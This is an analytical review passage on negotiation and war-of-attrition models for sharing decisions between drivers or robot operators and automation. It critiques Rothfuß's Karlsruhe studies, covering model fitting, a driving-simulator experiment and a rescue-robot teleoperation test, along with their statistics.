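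The newest international rules divide the work differently. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and that they take effect in January 2027. Under the draft that a UN working party approved in January 2026, an active driving system performs all the tactical and operational functions needed to operate the vehicle, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Operational functions include steering and braking, and tactical ones include deciding when to change lanes or whether a gap in traffic is large enough. Engineers usually class the choice of destination and route separately, as strategic.

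A dispute at an intersection involves both kinds of function. The draft leaves the choice of route with the person in the car, but the system decides whether the car can make the turn safely, which is a tactical question. This is nearly the reverse of Rothfuß's proposal, since the system gets the functions in which a mistake could injure someone and the person keeps the choice of route, which is often a matter of convenience. The division doesn't by itself establish whether an occupant's command may override the system. But it suggests a narrower role for both models, in which the driver and the automation negotiate only over roads that the system has already found safe to take.

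## Do people concede in the way the models predict?

Both designs depend on when drivers give way. Rothfuß's thesis reports a study from early summer 2020 in which the Karlsruhe group measured how people give way. The group had planned for pairs of people to make decisions together in one room, but pandemic restrictions in Germany ruled that out. Instead, the group emailed participants a program to run at home that played the part of the other person.

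### Four buttons and twelve seconds

Twenty-seven people took part, about two thirds of them engineers, research associates or students. In each round, they had four buttons and 12 seconds to agree with the program, as in the example conflict, which was one of the scenarios. Participants earned the points marked on the chosen button if they reached an agreement, and nothing otherwise. Nobody was paid, so the points served only as a score.

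In most rounds the program conceded at a steady rate (ε = 1). In the study's version of the negotiation formula, the target falls to the value of the worst option instead of to zero. In the example conflict, the program therefore offered option 3 after 8 seconds and option 2 after 10. Its target reached the value of option 1, the participant's favourite, only at the deadline. In 6 of the 24 scored rounds the program held out, so that participants wouldn't conclude that it always had to give way. In a second set of 24 rounds, participants could also mark a choice as important with a double or triple click.

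Rothfuß excluded three people who didn't try to score as many points as possible and analysed the other 24. The analysis also left out rounds in which the two sides failed to agree, the participant moved from a less valued option to a more valued one, or the participant made only a single offer at the start or end. Rothfuß did not regard such behaviour as rational cooperative decision making.

### How the group fitted the models

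The negotiation model had only one unknown, the concession rate ε. For each round, the group looked for the ε that brought the target curve closest to the participant's concessions. It measured closeness by the squared difference, in points, between the value of each new offer and the target at that moment.

For the war of attrition, the gaps between the numbers on the buttons gave the participant's stakes. The group assumed that participants considered all possible stakes of the program equally likely. That left the cost curve, which the group wrote as

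c(t) = θ₁ · t^θ₂

Here θ₁ sets the height of the curve and θ₂ its shape. The group adjusted both until the thresholds were as close as possible to the times when the participant conceded. This fit minimised errors in seconds, while the negotiation fit minimised errors in points.

If a participant concedes only once, some value of ε always matches that concession exactly, so Rothfuß judged the models only on rounds with at least two concessions. There were 62 of these, from 16 people, out of as many as 576 rounds in the first set. For each round, the thesis gives the largest gap between an actual concession and the fitted prediction.

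| | Negotiation model | War of attrition |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters fitted | 1 | 2 |
| Largest timing error, average over 62 rounds | 420 ms | 417 ms |
| Standard deviation | 978 ms | 543 ms |
| Worst round | 7.3 s | 4.8 s |

The average errors are no longer than a human reaction time, so Rothfuß attributes them to noise in how people operate the interface and concludes that both models are suitable for describing how people concede.

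The average concession rate in these rounds was 0.2. With button values of 7, 5, 3 and 1, a person with this rate gives up the first choice after 9.6 of the 12 seconds (9.3 with the version of the formula used earlier). Most people thus gave way late, as they had in the earlier experiments by Vahidov and colleagues. But rates varied widely between people, from 0.001 to 2.8 when Rothfuß included rounds with a single concession. A participant with the highest rate would drop the first choice after about half a second. At least five participants always made their second offer in the last second.

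The average may not describe ordinary disputes well because of how the group selected the 62 rounds. Against the steadily conceding program, a person with a rate of 0.2 would reach agreement after at most one concession, so the round would not qualify. In each of the 62 rounds, then, either the person must have conceded faster than that or the program must have held out. The program held out in all four examples that Rothfuß prints for the negotiation model. The recommended starting value for a car's automation comes from these 62 rounds.

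### Why a close fit is weak evidence

A cost curve with two adjustable parameters can fit any two concessions exactly, as long as the second comes later than the first. In the example conflict, one imaginary participant concedes after 7 and 9 seconds, and another after 2 and 9 seconds. If both think every stake from 0 to 6 points is equally likely, the best fits are as follows.

| Concessions at | Negotiation: ε | Largest error | War of attrition: θ₂ | Largest error |
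|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s and 9 s | 0.57 | 0.6 s | 4.1 | 0 |
| 2 s and 9 s | 1.35 | 2.0 s | 0.7 | 0 |

The negotiation model doesn't fit the second participant as well, because a single concession rate can't produce both a quick first concession and a long wait before the next. The war-of-attrition model fits both participants perfectly and would fit almost anyone else who conceded twice. Some of the fits to real participants are similarly close. For one of them, the error was less than a ten-millionth of a second, far more precise than anyone can click a button.

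The fitted curves also differ too much to suggest a common human pattern. The exponent θ₂ ranged from 0.0005 to 14.5. At the lowest value, nearly all the cost of waiting arises in the first second. At the highest, the cost after 9 seconds is still under 2 per cent of the cost at the deadline. The recommendation to use a curve proportional to t² is based on the average exponent of 1.95, although many participants' curves looked nothing like that.

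By this measure the negotiation model did rather well. Its average timing error was almost the same, even though it had one fewer parameter and the group fitted it to points instead of seconds. It was also at a disadvantage because, in the study's version of the formula, the target reaches the value of the worst option only at the deadline, whatever the concession rate. If a participant accepted the 1-point button after 5 seconds, the model's prediction would be 7 seconds too late.

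Both results are hard to interpret because Rothfuß did not compare the models with a simpler rule, such as predicting that each person will concede at their usual time. That rule would have been hard to improve on for the people who always waited until the last second.

### Do the values affect the timing?

Both models predict that people hold out longer when they have more to lose by conceding. The study could test this because it varied the gap between the participant's first and second choices while keeping the program's behaviour the same. The predictions below use the average concession rate for the negotiation model. For the war of attrition, they assume that stakes from 0 to 6 points are equally likely and that c(t) = 0.05t².

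| Value of first and second choice | First concession, negotiation | First concession, war of attrition |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 6 | 8.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 7 and 5 | 9.6 s | 2.9 s |
| 7 and 3 | 11.1 s | 7.2 s |

Rothfuß noticed no clear influence of these patterns on when people made their offers. If that is right, it counts against both models and weakens the argument for equal authority, which depends on the side with more at stake holding out longer.

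The thesis doesn't draw this conclusion. It tests whether each person's concession rate stayed the same. For 19 of 23 people (83 per cent), the rates didn't differ significantly between the three patterns. In a similar test, where the participant's values stayed the same but the program conceded earlier or later, 18 of 22 people (82 per cent) showed no significant change. The negotiation model predicts a constant rate in both cases.

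However, concession rates and timing can't both be constant. Someone who always conceded after 9 seconds, whatever the buttons were worth, would have a concession rate of 0.16 in the first row of the table, 0.26 in the second and 0.71 in the third. The most likely explanation is that the data were too sparse to reveal a change in either. Each person contributed at most nine values to a test, three for each pattern, and with so few values the result is significant only if the three groups hardly overlap. Failing to find a change is therefore poor evidence that people are consistent.

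Some people probably changed, because four of 23 showed a significant difference and only about one would be expected to by chance at the 5 per cent level. Four of 22 reacted to the program's behaviour, which the basic negotiation model doesn't allow for. Two people appear in both groups, so some drivers may respond to their circumstances while others follow a habit.

A more revealing test of the war of attrition used the same cost curve for more and more of the data, because the game assumes that a single curve applies to everyone.

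| One cost curve for | Average largest error | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Each person and type of scenario | 671 ms | 6.7 s |
| Each person | 3,587 ms | 9.3 s |
| Everyone | 4,369 ms | 9.0 s |

Using one curve for everyone, as the game requires, gives an average error of more than a third of the available time. Even a rule that predicted every concession at 6 seconds would never be off by more than 6 seconds.

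Adapting a war-of-attrition automation to the individual driver, as Rothfuß recommends, would probably help only a little. Giving each person a separate curve reduced the average error from 4.4 to 3.6 seconds, and the difference was not statistically significant. The error fell much more when each person had a separate curve for each type of scenario. Scenario types differ in what the buttons are worth and in how the program behaves. The threshold formula is supposed to account for the participant's stakes already, so if the curve has to change when the stakes do, the formula is probably wrong about how stakes affect timing.

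The thesis contains no equivalent check for the negotiation model, so it's unclear how much worse that model would do with one concession rate per person.

### Waiting was free

In the five scenarios where both sides might concede, the program's target reached the value of the participant's favourite only at the deadline, so the best a participant could realistically get was the second choice. The timing of the concession did not affect the score. A participant who offered the second choice after 1 second earned the same points as one who offered it after 11 seconds, provided that neither conceded further.

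Some participants waited until the last second, which Rothfuß takes as a sign that the study didn't encourage everyone to weigh the values. But waiting was sensible, because it lost them no points and the program might give way first. The only risk was missing the deadline. Participants could repeat the practice rounds as often as they liked, so they had the chance to discover this.

The fitted disagreement costs are hard to interpret because no such costs built up in the task. The curves must represent something else, perhaps impatience or the fear of running out of time. A dispute on the road also takes up the driver's attention, and nobody in the study was driving. The task displayed points on each road, so the researchers knew exactly what every option was worth to the participants, whereas a car has to estimate this along with the driver's concession rate.

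### The partner and the missing disputes

The study replaced the second person with a program, so its results are weaker evidence of how people concede in general. Adam, Teubner and Gimpel found that people showed less emotion when bargaining with computer agents than with other people and, when there was little urgency, were less likely to accept a computer's offers. A computer partner is still arguably the better choice for a study about cars.

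The program also followed a fixed schedule and ignored what the participant did, so nobody could find out whether a concession would be returned. The study therefore can't show much about how people respond to each other's concessions, which both models largely leave out.

Excluding rounds without agreement also affects the results. A participant who refused to accept 1 point from a stubborn program produced a deadlock of the kind a car's designer has to plan for, but the analysis discarded it. Such refusals would fit a different theory. *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (2025) models a person and a robot carrying an object together. Discomfort builds up while the two move in a way the person dislikes, and the person's stubbornness grows exponentially with it. Once it passes a set level, the robot follows the person. This is a modelling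 assumption, not a measurement, but it is the opposite of the Karlsruhe assumption that people soften over time. Data limited to disputes in which somebody gave way can't show which assumption is right.

### What would be a fair test

A fair test would use the models to predict decisions that were not used to fit them. The 2020 data would allow a modest version because participants met most scenarios three times. The group could fit a person's concession rate or cost curve to two rounds and predict the third. A harder version would predict how someone behaves when the stakes are new, as an automated vehicle must do at an unfamiliar junction. Either version should include the deadlocks and compare the models with a simple rule of habit.

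Changing the deadline would also distinguish the two models. The negotiation model predicts that concessions will shift with the deadline, while the war of attrition predicts no shift if the cost curve stays the same.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether people concede in the way the models predict. The driving experiment by Rothfus and colleagues measured how well people did with different vehicle designs, not whether the models predicted their concessions. Later work at the same institute has moved away from conceding on a schedule. Schneider and colleagues dropped the deadline for their hospital robot because an artificial one would make its behaviour unintuitive, and because different people would probably want different deadlines. Their robot instead reacts to how much the patient concedes. In 2024, *Reacting on human stubbornness in human-machine trajectory planning*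 reported that no validated model of human stubbornness existed for this kind of task. It proposed inferring stubbornness from how hard a person pushes against the robot and how far the robot departs from the path the person wants. Both projects tested their methods only in simulation.

### Lessons for timing and the interface

Rothfuß judged the study's limit of 3 seconds per option appropriate and kept it for the later driving experiment. Most participants made their first offer within 2 seconds, and some said they had enough time to decide consciously. This is weak support for the limit, because the study tested only one duration and the participants who commented were sitting at a computer with nothing else to do. A longer limit might not lead to more careful decisions, since the people who waited until the last second could simply have waited longer.

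Rothfuß also recommends starting the process when the human makes a first choice. In the study, the clock started automatically, and some participants did little until shortly before the deadline, when they reacted to what the program had offered. Asking the driver to choose first ensures that they have looked at the options, but they can still hold back their next offer until the end, which was the source of most of the delay. Waiting for the choice also can't delay the car, so a driver who is slow to choose leaves less time for the dispute.

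The interface has to make it obvious when a dispute begins and ends. Participants saw a 3-second countdown before each round and a shrinking bar during it. Rothfuß thought their first offers were rather slow given this warning, and suspected that the interface or the rapid succession of rounds was the cause. A visible countdown is fair, since the driver can't otherwise know when the decision will be final, but it also lets people see exactly how long they can hold out.

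Participants made little use of the option to mark a choice as important. According to the thesis, a quarter never used it and only a third used it intensively, though the head count given for the intensive users, six of 24, is also a quarter. Rothfuß suggests making the benefit of such signals clearer. In this study, however, they had no benefit, because participants lost points for each signal and the signals did not affect the program's schedule.

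Five people's concession rates changed significantly once the signals were available. But one of the five never used the signals, and everyone did the rounds with signals last, so practice may explain the change just as well.

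## Which design worked best with drivers in the simulator?

The negotiation and war-of-attrition designs both give the driver and the car equal authority. In a driving simulator at Karlsruhe, people lost less time in traffic and were more satisfied with either design than with a car in which one side always decided. The experiment showed no difference between the two designs.

The experiment was part of Maximilian Wörner's 2020 master's thesis. Rothfuß's doctoral thesis describes it in detail, and Rothfuß and colleagues published it as a journal article in 2023.

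### Six minutes through a grid of streets

Thirty-three people took part, 27 men and 6 women. Their ages ranged from 22 to 57, with an average of 29. All had a driving licence, and ten had some experience with driving simulators. Each participant sat in a driver's seat in front of three screens. The simulated car drove itself, so nobody used the simulator's steering wheel or pedals. Participants only chose which way the car went at each intersection, using a touchscreen to the right of the seat.

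The simulated city was a grid of 12 by 8 intersections, with the start and the destination at opposite corners. On a clear street, the car took 14.5 seconds to get from one intersection to the next. Other vehicles could slow it down, and participants knew how long each type would delay them.

| Vehicle in the way | Delay | Delay steps |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 3.6 s | 1 |
| Van | 7.3 s | 2 |
| Bus | 14.5 s | 4 |
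| Lorry | 29 s | 8 |

Rothfuß measures all delays in steps of 3.6 seconds. The best possible route involved 17 decisions and 29 delay steps and took about six minutes.

Before each intersection, a head-up display showed an arrow for each available road and counted down 3 seconds. After the countdown, the driver had to choose a road, and the automation's first choice appeared immediately afterward. From then on, both could offer further roads at any time. The arrows changed colour to show what each side had offered, and turned green when the two agreed. The driver and the automation had 9 seconds in total, 3 for each road, and a shrinking bar showed the time left.

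The countdown and the decision together took up 12 of the 14.5 seconds between intersections on a clear street, so participants were making decisions almost continuously.

After each decision, the screen showed how much time the chosen road had added compared with the best one, and the total for the drive so far. Participants also sat through the delay, because the car slowed behind the other vehicle.

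### What the driver and the automation knew

Participants could see the traffic at the next intersection and a map with their position and destination. The automation had data on traffic throughout the city, but its information about the next intersection was sometimes wrong. Rothfuß justifies these errors by noting that a real vehicle needs time to update its information about its surroundings. The instructions covered both the automation's wider knowledge and its possible errors.

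The designers arranged the traffic and the false data to create three kinds of situation. In a conflict, the two sides preferred different roads, with a gap of at least three steps between each side's first and second choices. In a persuasion scenario, one side had a strong preference, while the other's first and second choices differed by only one step. In a trivial scenario, both sides preferred the same road.

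| Situation | Whole grid | Best route |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict, automation's data correct | 15 | 2 |
| Conflict, automation's data wrong | 14 | 4 |
| Automation has the strong preference, data correct | 16 | 4 |
| Automation has the strong preference, data wrong | 7 | 2 |
| Driver has the strong preference, data correct | 10 | 2 |
| Both prefer the same road | 30 | 3 |

Two made-up junctions show what the driver had to work out. In both, the driver prefers to turn left because that road is clear, and the automation prefers to go straight on. All figures are in delay steps.

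| | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Junction A** | | | |
| Delay the driver can see | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Total delay, automation's data | 9 | 5 | 11 |
| True total delay | 9 | 5 | 11 |
| **Junction B** | | | |
| Delay the driver can see | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Total delay, automation's data | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| True total delay | 4 | 9 | 7 |

At junction A the driver should give way, because going left would take four extra steps. At junction B the driver should hold out, because the automation's data don't include the lorry on the road ahead. Neither side has all the information, but if the car proposes driving up behind a lorry, the driver can infer that it may not have detected the lorry.

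### The four designs

When the driver led, the automation might propose a different road but always accepted the driver's choice without resistance. When the automation led, the driver could propose other roads, but the car always took the automation's first choice.

In the two equal-authority designs, the automation ranked roads only by total time to the destination. The negotiating automation began with a concession rate of 0.3, above the average of 0.2 from the on-screen study, and could adapt it between 0.1 and 0.5. Its adaptation rule gave an agreement at the deadline half the value of an immediate one (β = 0.5). The war-of-attrition automation used a quadratic cost curve and began by treating all possible levels of the driver's stakes as equally likely. If the disagreement lasted until the deadline, the driver prevailed in the negotiation design and the automation prevailed in the war-of-attrition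 design.

In both designs, the clock started with the driver's first choice. If a driver took 2 seconds to choose, 7 seconds remained for the dispute, and the automation made its concessions correspondingly sooner.

The published settings let us estimate when each automation would first give way. That time depends on how far its second choice falls below its first, expressed as a share of the difference between its best and worst roads. The estimates assume that the driver chooses immediately, the driver's possible stakes range from 0 to 1, and the disagreement cost reaches 1 at the deadline.

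| Gap between first and second choice | Negotiation | War of attrition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 s | 0.7 s |
| 0.3 | 6.3 s | 2.1 s |
| 0.5 | 7.3 s | 4.0 s |
| 0.7 | 8.1 s | 6.4 s |
| 0.9 | 8.7 s | Not before the deadline |

For gaps up to about 0.8, the war-of-attrition automation gives way sooner than the negotiating one, even though Rothfuß places its design closer to automation leadership. (These are starting values, and both designs adjusted to the driver during the experiment.)

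The automation's gap is 0.67 at junction A and 0.5 at junction B. If the driver insists on going left at both, the four designs produce the following results.

| Design | Junction A | Junction B |
|---|---|---|
| Driver leads | Left | Left |
| Automation leads | Straight on | Straight on |
| Negotiation | Left, after 8.0 s | Left, after 7.3 s |
| War of attrition | Left, after 5.9 s | Left, after 4.0 s |
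| Best road | Straight on | Left |

With either equal-authority design, the vehicle takes the best road at both junctions only if the driver gives way at junction A and holds out at junction B.

### The results

Each participant drove once with each design, without being told which was which. Rothfuß measured performance by how many delay steps a drive added to the best possible route. After each drive, participants also rated it on a five-point scale. The analysis covers four of the questions:

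- whether the overall cooperation was satisfying
- whether the partner's behaviour was reliable, which Rothfuß uses as the measure of trust
- whether the interaction was intuitive
- whether the partner's behaviour was transparent

Rothfuß shows the results for each design as box plots, without giving means or standard deviations. The scale for added travel time ends at 50 steps, or about three minutes.

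The main analysis combined the two equal-authority designs and compared them with the two leader-follower designs. It used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the drives together and produces a number, H, that is larger when the groups' average ranks are further apart. The difference is significant at the 5 per cent level if H is above 3.84 for two groups or 7.8 for four. The last column gives a rough probability, based on the two-group result, that a randomly chosen equal-authority drive did better than a randomly chosen leader-follower drive.

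| Measure | H, two groups | H, four designs | Chance that equal authority did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added travel time | 72.1 | 64.8 | About 90% |
| Satisfaction | 83.8 | 84.8 | Over 90% |
| Trust | 52.5 | 52.7 | About 85% |
| Intuitiveness | 24.2 | 24.9 | About 75% |
| Transparency | 7.6 | 11.4 | About 37% |

These are large differences. The equal-authority designs did better on everything except transparency, where Rothfuß had expected them to do worse.

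The two H values for travel time can't both be right if they come from the same drives. Dividing the same data into more groups can never reduce H, but here it falls from 72.1 to 64.8. Both values are so far above the threshold that the mistake probably doesn't affect the conclusion.

Rothfuß also compared each pair of designs with t-tests, which gave these p-values.

| | Travel time | Satisfaction | Trust | Intuitiveness | Transparency |
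|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation and driver leads | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| War of attrition and driver leads | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.003 | 0.026 |
| Negotiation and automation leads | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.004 | 1 |
| War of attrition and automation leads | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 1 |
| Negotiation and war of attrition | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Driver leads and automation leads | 0.042 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.304 |

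### Joint decisions compared with a driver in charge

Both equal-authority designs led to shorter travel times than the driver-led design, and participants found them more satisfying, trustworthy and intuitive. They rated the driver-led car as more transparent, which makes sense because it always did what they chose.

The comparison with the negotiation design is the most informative because a driver who made the same first choices and never gave way would take the same roads with both designs. The improvement must therefore have come from drivers choosing differently when the automation resisted.

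There are at least two possible reasons. Drivers may have taken the automation's persistence as a sign that it had good reason for its choice, which is an assumption behind the argument for equal authority. Or the dispute may have given them a few seconds to notice the automation's proposal and reconsider. In that case, a driver-led car that displayed its recommendation before the driver chose might have done just as well. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the driver always chose first and the driver-led car didn't resist.

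Rothfuß left out a car that gave advice, reasoning that the situations were too clear for decision support to help. This isn't convincing, because drivers couldn't see any traffic beyond the next intersection. At junction A, a display showing "left: 9, straight on: 5" would have given the driver almost all the relevant information. Existing navigation systems can compare the travel times of different routes, so the experiment's driver-led car gave drivers less help than they could already get.

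Participants were no more satisfied when they were in charge than when the automation was and overruled them at every disputed intersection. They criticised both arrangements, describing the automation-led car as "too dominant" and the driver-led one as "taking no responsibility". This is some evidence against the worry that drivers will reject any car that resists them, at least when they are trying to save time and know that the car has information they lack.

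### Joint decisions compared with an automation in charge

The equal-authority designs also beat the automation-led design on every measure except transparency, where there was no significant difference. Participants noticed a "will to compromise" in the equal-authority cars and described the automation-led car as "unresponsive to suggestions".

The significance of the travel-time result depends on the automation's false data. Correct data give the automation all the information it needs to find the fastest road, so if its data had been correct everywhere, the automation-led car would have taken the best route on every drive, and the other designs could at most have equalled it. The driver could improve on the automation's choice only where its data were wrong, which was the case at 21 of the 92 intersections in the table. The share was larger on the best route, at 6 of 17 intersections.

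The automation-led car also ignored the participants, so as described it should have taken the same route on all 33 drives. Its travel time therefore depended on where the designers had placed the false data, and the t-test in effect compared the other designs with a number the designers had fixed in advance. The automation-led car would have done better with fewer errors in the data, and with few enough it would have beaten the equal-authority designs.

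Rothfuß's pairwise test found a significant difference in travel time between the two leader-follower designs (p = 0.042). Yet Rothfuß argues that they didn't differ significantly, and that the automation-led car was therefore reasonably designed and didn't distort the results. Even if the travel times had been similar, that would show only that the designers had handicapped the two leaders about equally.

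### Did the set-up favour joint decisions?

The experiment deliberately gave each side information that the other lacked. Rothfuß requires that neither partner in such experiments always outperform the other, and the argument for equal authority already assumes this. The experiment therefore tested equal authority under conditions chosen to suit it.

Those conditions made a benefit possible but didn't guarantee one. Drivers could have given way in the wrong cases at junctions like A and B, or held out everywhere and wasted time. In the experiment, people with a few minutes of training used the machine's resistance to make better choices.

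MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) summarises a large meta-analysis, which found that humans and AI together often made worse decisions than the better of the two would have made alone. In the simulator, where the combination succeeded, each side had a clear and separate source of useful information, and the participants knew what it was. Drivers on a real road would often have to guess whether they or the vehicle was better informed.

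The driver and the automation also had the same goal. Participants were told to reach the destination as quickly as possible, and the automation calculated the fastest route, so all their disagreements came from differences in information. If drivers had been able to report something like "lorry straight ahead" with one tap, the automation could in principle have resolved each disagreement by correcting its data and recalculating the best road, without any negotiation. The experiment didn't include a car with this feature. It also didn't include disputes in which the driver wanted something other than a quick journey, such as a quieter street, where correcting the data wouldn't help.

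### Negotiation compared with the war of attrition

Rothfuß compared the two equal-authority designs only in the follow-up t-tests, which found no significant difference on any measure. Neither of the experiment's hypotheses concerned how these two designs differed.

All five p-values are exactly 1, as are ten of the thirty across all pairwise comparisons. An uncorrected t-test gives a p-value of 1 only if the two averages are identical, so Rothfuß probably corrected for the number of comparisons by multiplying each p-value by six and capping the result at 1, although the thesis doesn't mention a correction. If so, a value of 1 means only that the original p-value was above about 0.17.

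The experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. With 33 drives per design and this correction, a t-test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is nearly 0.9 standard deviations. The failure to find a difference therefore doesn't show that the designs are equally good.

The two designs also had different deadline rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the models. The war-of-attrition design's rule favoured the automation, but with the published settings its automation usually gave way earlier, which helps the driver. These effects could have cancelled out. A fair comparison would use the same deadline rule for both models and adjust the settings so that the two automations held out for similar lengths of time.

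Nothing clearly suggests that the designers favoured one model. Both used the same utilities, learned from the driver's behaviour and took some of their settings from the on-screen study. But Rothfuß doesn't report trying other settings, so a slower cost curve or a lower concession rate might have changed the result.

It would also help to know how often each design reached the deadline without an agreement. If this hardly ever happened, the different deadline rules had little effect on the journey. Rothfuß's proposed measures for such experiments include the balance of concessions between the partners and the effort they spend on communication. The thesis reports neither for the driving experiment, so it is unclear whether travel times were shorter mainly because drivers conceded or because the automation did.

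### Did people rate the partner or the score?

Participants were more satisfied with drives that added less delay, with an average correlation of −0.81 between satisfaction and travel time. Rothfuß presents this as a link between good cooperation and satisfaction, but after every decision the screen had shown participants how much time they had lost, so they may have been rating their time loss as much as the automation's behaviour.

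The higher satisfaction is therefore not independent evidence for equal authority. Drivers in a real car don't see how their route compares with the best possible one. If they give way to the automation and then wait behind a bus, they don't find out that the other road would have been worse, so they might like the same design less. The simulator's feedback could also have taught participants when to rely on the automation, which would have improved their decisions as well as their ratings.

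Rothfuß suggests another explanation, that people trusted an automation that made concessions and therefore found it more satisfying and intuitive. The comments about a will to compromise support this. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to hide the score from some participants.

Participants did not rate the driver-led car as significantly more transparent than the automation-led car (p = 0.304), although Rothfuß writes in the discussion that they found it significantly more transparent than all three other designs. The automation-led car was rated no more transparent than the equal-authority designs, so a car that always keeps to its own choice doesn't necessarily seem easier to understand than one that negotiates.

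The thesis doesn't report the results of several other questions in the questionnaire. These asked how strenuous each drive was, how willing participants and their partners were to compromise, and whether participants noticed a change in their partner's behaviour. The question about effort matters most for everyday use. In a few written comments, participants called the leader-follower cars "strenuous", but these comments don't show how all 33 people rated the effort.

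### Order, repetition and the number of tests

All four drives used the same grid and traffic, so the researchers rotated the map by a multiple of 90 degrees each time to keep participants from recognising it. They also varied the order of the designs between participants and provided a practice drive on a smaller grid.

Rotating the map changes how it looks on the screen, but not the sequence of turns or the vehicles in front of the car. A participant who remembered a lorry to the right at the first intersection would see it there again on the next drive. Varying the order of the designs spreads the advantage of remembering the route across them, so this advantage is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one in travel time. The thesis doesn't report whether participants improved from the first drive to the fourth, or whether driving with a stubborn automation affected how they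 behaved with the next one.

The statistical tests are designed for data in which each drive was made by a different person, but the same 33 people drove with all four designs. A test that compared each person's drives with one another would suit the data better. It would probably also be more sensitive, because it would remove differences between generally fast and slow decision makers. Such a test would be unlikely to overturn the large differences, but it might have revealed a small one between negotiation and the war of attrition.

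Rothfuß ran ten Kruskal-Wallis tests and thirty pairwise comparisons. Even if the designs were all the same, about two of these forty uncorrected tests would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. The main results for travel time, satisfaction, trust and intuitiveness would remain significant after a strict correction for all forty tests, but the result for transparency (p = 0.006) would not.

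Rothfuß's thesis concludes that the experiment "evidently reveals" a human preference for equal partnership. In the journal article, Rothfuß and colleagues write more cautiously that it "may be beneficial" to design machines as equal partners. The cautious wording suits a single experiment with mostly young, male participants.

### From travel time to safety and comfort

The experiment measured how well people chose between traffic delays and didn't measure safety. The simulated car handled all the steering and braking, and the worst consequence of a mistake was a longer wait. The shorter travel times therefore don't show that equal authority would be safe if one of the roads were flooded or closed.

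The experiment also didn't test whether choosing the turns keeps drivers more alert. It didn't measure how well participants could take over the car, or what they noticed besides the vehicles that affected their score. The touchscreen and countdown could even have drawn their attention away from the road.

Comfort is also hard to judge from a drive with so many disputes. The driver and the automation preferred different roads at 14 of the 17 intersections on the best route. An experiment needs many disputes in a short time, but few people would accept that many on the way to work. If an ordinary journey had only one dispute, the resistance would be less tiring, but the driver would also have much less chance to learn what it meant.

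## Do the findings hold for other shared decisions and for drivers of other cars?

The driving simulator tests covered one kind of decision, which road to take. Rothfuß, Chiou and colleagues (2022) worked with the Extreme Robotics Lab at the University of Birmingham to apply the negotiation model to another kind, whether a person or the software should steer a remotely operated robot (*A Negotiation-Theoretic Framework for Control Authority Transfer in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*). Rothfuß's thesis describes the experiment in detail.

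### Who steers the rescue robot?

The robot was a simulated ground vehicle on a search-and-rescue mission. Its operator watched a camera feed and a map, and could either steer with a joypad or let the robot drive itself to its destination. These were the only two options, but either side could reopen the choice between them at any moment.

In the existing system, either the operator or the software could switch the steering mode, and the other could immediately switch it back. The software measured how far the robot's movement differed from what a route planner would have done, as an error g between 0 and 1. If g grew too large, the software changed the mode and sounded the alarm that aircraft use when the autopilot disconnects. This caused trouble whenever the operator had a good reason to leave the planned route. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019),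 an earlier paper on this kind of system, had suggested a negotiation interface as an alternative to "aggressive override".

The new system required a negotiation before each switch. Its software valued the current mode at 1 − g and the other mode at a fixed 0.8, so it ranked the other mode higher once the error exceeded 0.2. If the operator disagreed, the software gave way after

t = T · Δu^ε

Δu is the gap between the two values, ε is the concession rate and T is the time limit of 4 seconds. The formula uses the gap itself instead of a ratio, so the software gives way sooner when it has little at stake. The version for cars doesn't ensure this. With ε = 0.2, the average in the on-screen study, an error of 0.6 produces a gap of 0.4, and the software gives way after 3.3 seconds. With the largest possible gap, 0.8, it gives way after 3.8 seconds. An operator who insists therefore always wins,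 as a patient driver usually does in the negotiating car.

The researchers laid out the route to provoke disputes. At two points, the operator had to leave the planned path to inspect a victim and find three red balls nearby. The software had no information about this task, so it registered a growing error and tried to take over. At other points, either artificial sensor noise slowed the automatic steering for 15 seconds, or the operator had to add three-digit numbers while the robot was moving.

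Ten experienced robot operators, nine men and one woman, completed the route once with each system. Half of the comparison below uses the thesis's averages, and half uses its figures for each operator.

| | Negotiation | Override | Better with negotiation | Worse with negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 231 s | 238 s | 6 operators | 3 operators |
| Collisions | 0.8 | 1.8 | 7 | 0 |
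| Disputes | 7.1 | 8.7 | 9 | 1 |
| Workload score | 38.8 | 51.7 | 8 | 2 |

(The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire. The disputes under negotiation are those that the two sides settled.)

Rothfuß reports descriptive statistics but doesn't test whether chance could explain the differences. A paired t-test on the published figures gives p-values of about 0.15 for time and 0.08 for workload, so neither difference is significant at the 5 per cent level. The result for collisions is stronger, because all seven operators whose number of collisions changed did so in the same direction. If the two systems were equally safe, that would happen only about 1.6 per cent of the time.

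With the override system, 12 of the 18 collisions happened during a conflict over the steering. With the negotiating system, only 1 of 8 happened during a negotiation. The operators drove no more safely in general, with 6 collisions at other times under the override system and 7 under the negotiating system. The reduction came from fewer collisions while the operator and the software were taking control from each other. Rothfuß attributes those collisions to operators being unable to watch for obstacles during these struggles, and to the robot's sensors missing some of the boxes in its way.

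The experiment is good evidence against sudden changes of control, but weaker evidence for bargaining. A system that asked the operator before switching and waited four seconds for an answer might have prevented the same collisions, but the experiment didn't include one. It compared two forms of equal authority, one in which either side could override the other and one in which both had to agree. It didn't include a robot whose operator alone chose the mode, so it can't show whether equal authority works better than a leader-follower design. The negotiating software used only the basic model, without learning or adaptation, and nobody tested a war-of-attrition version.

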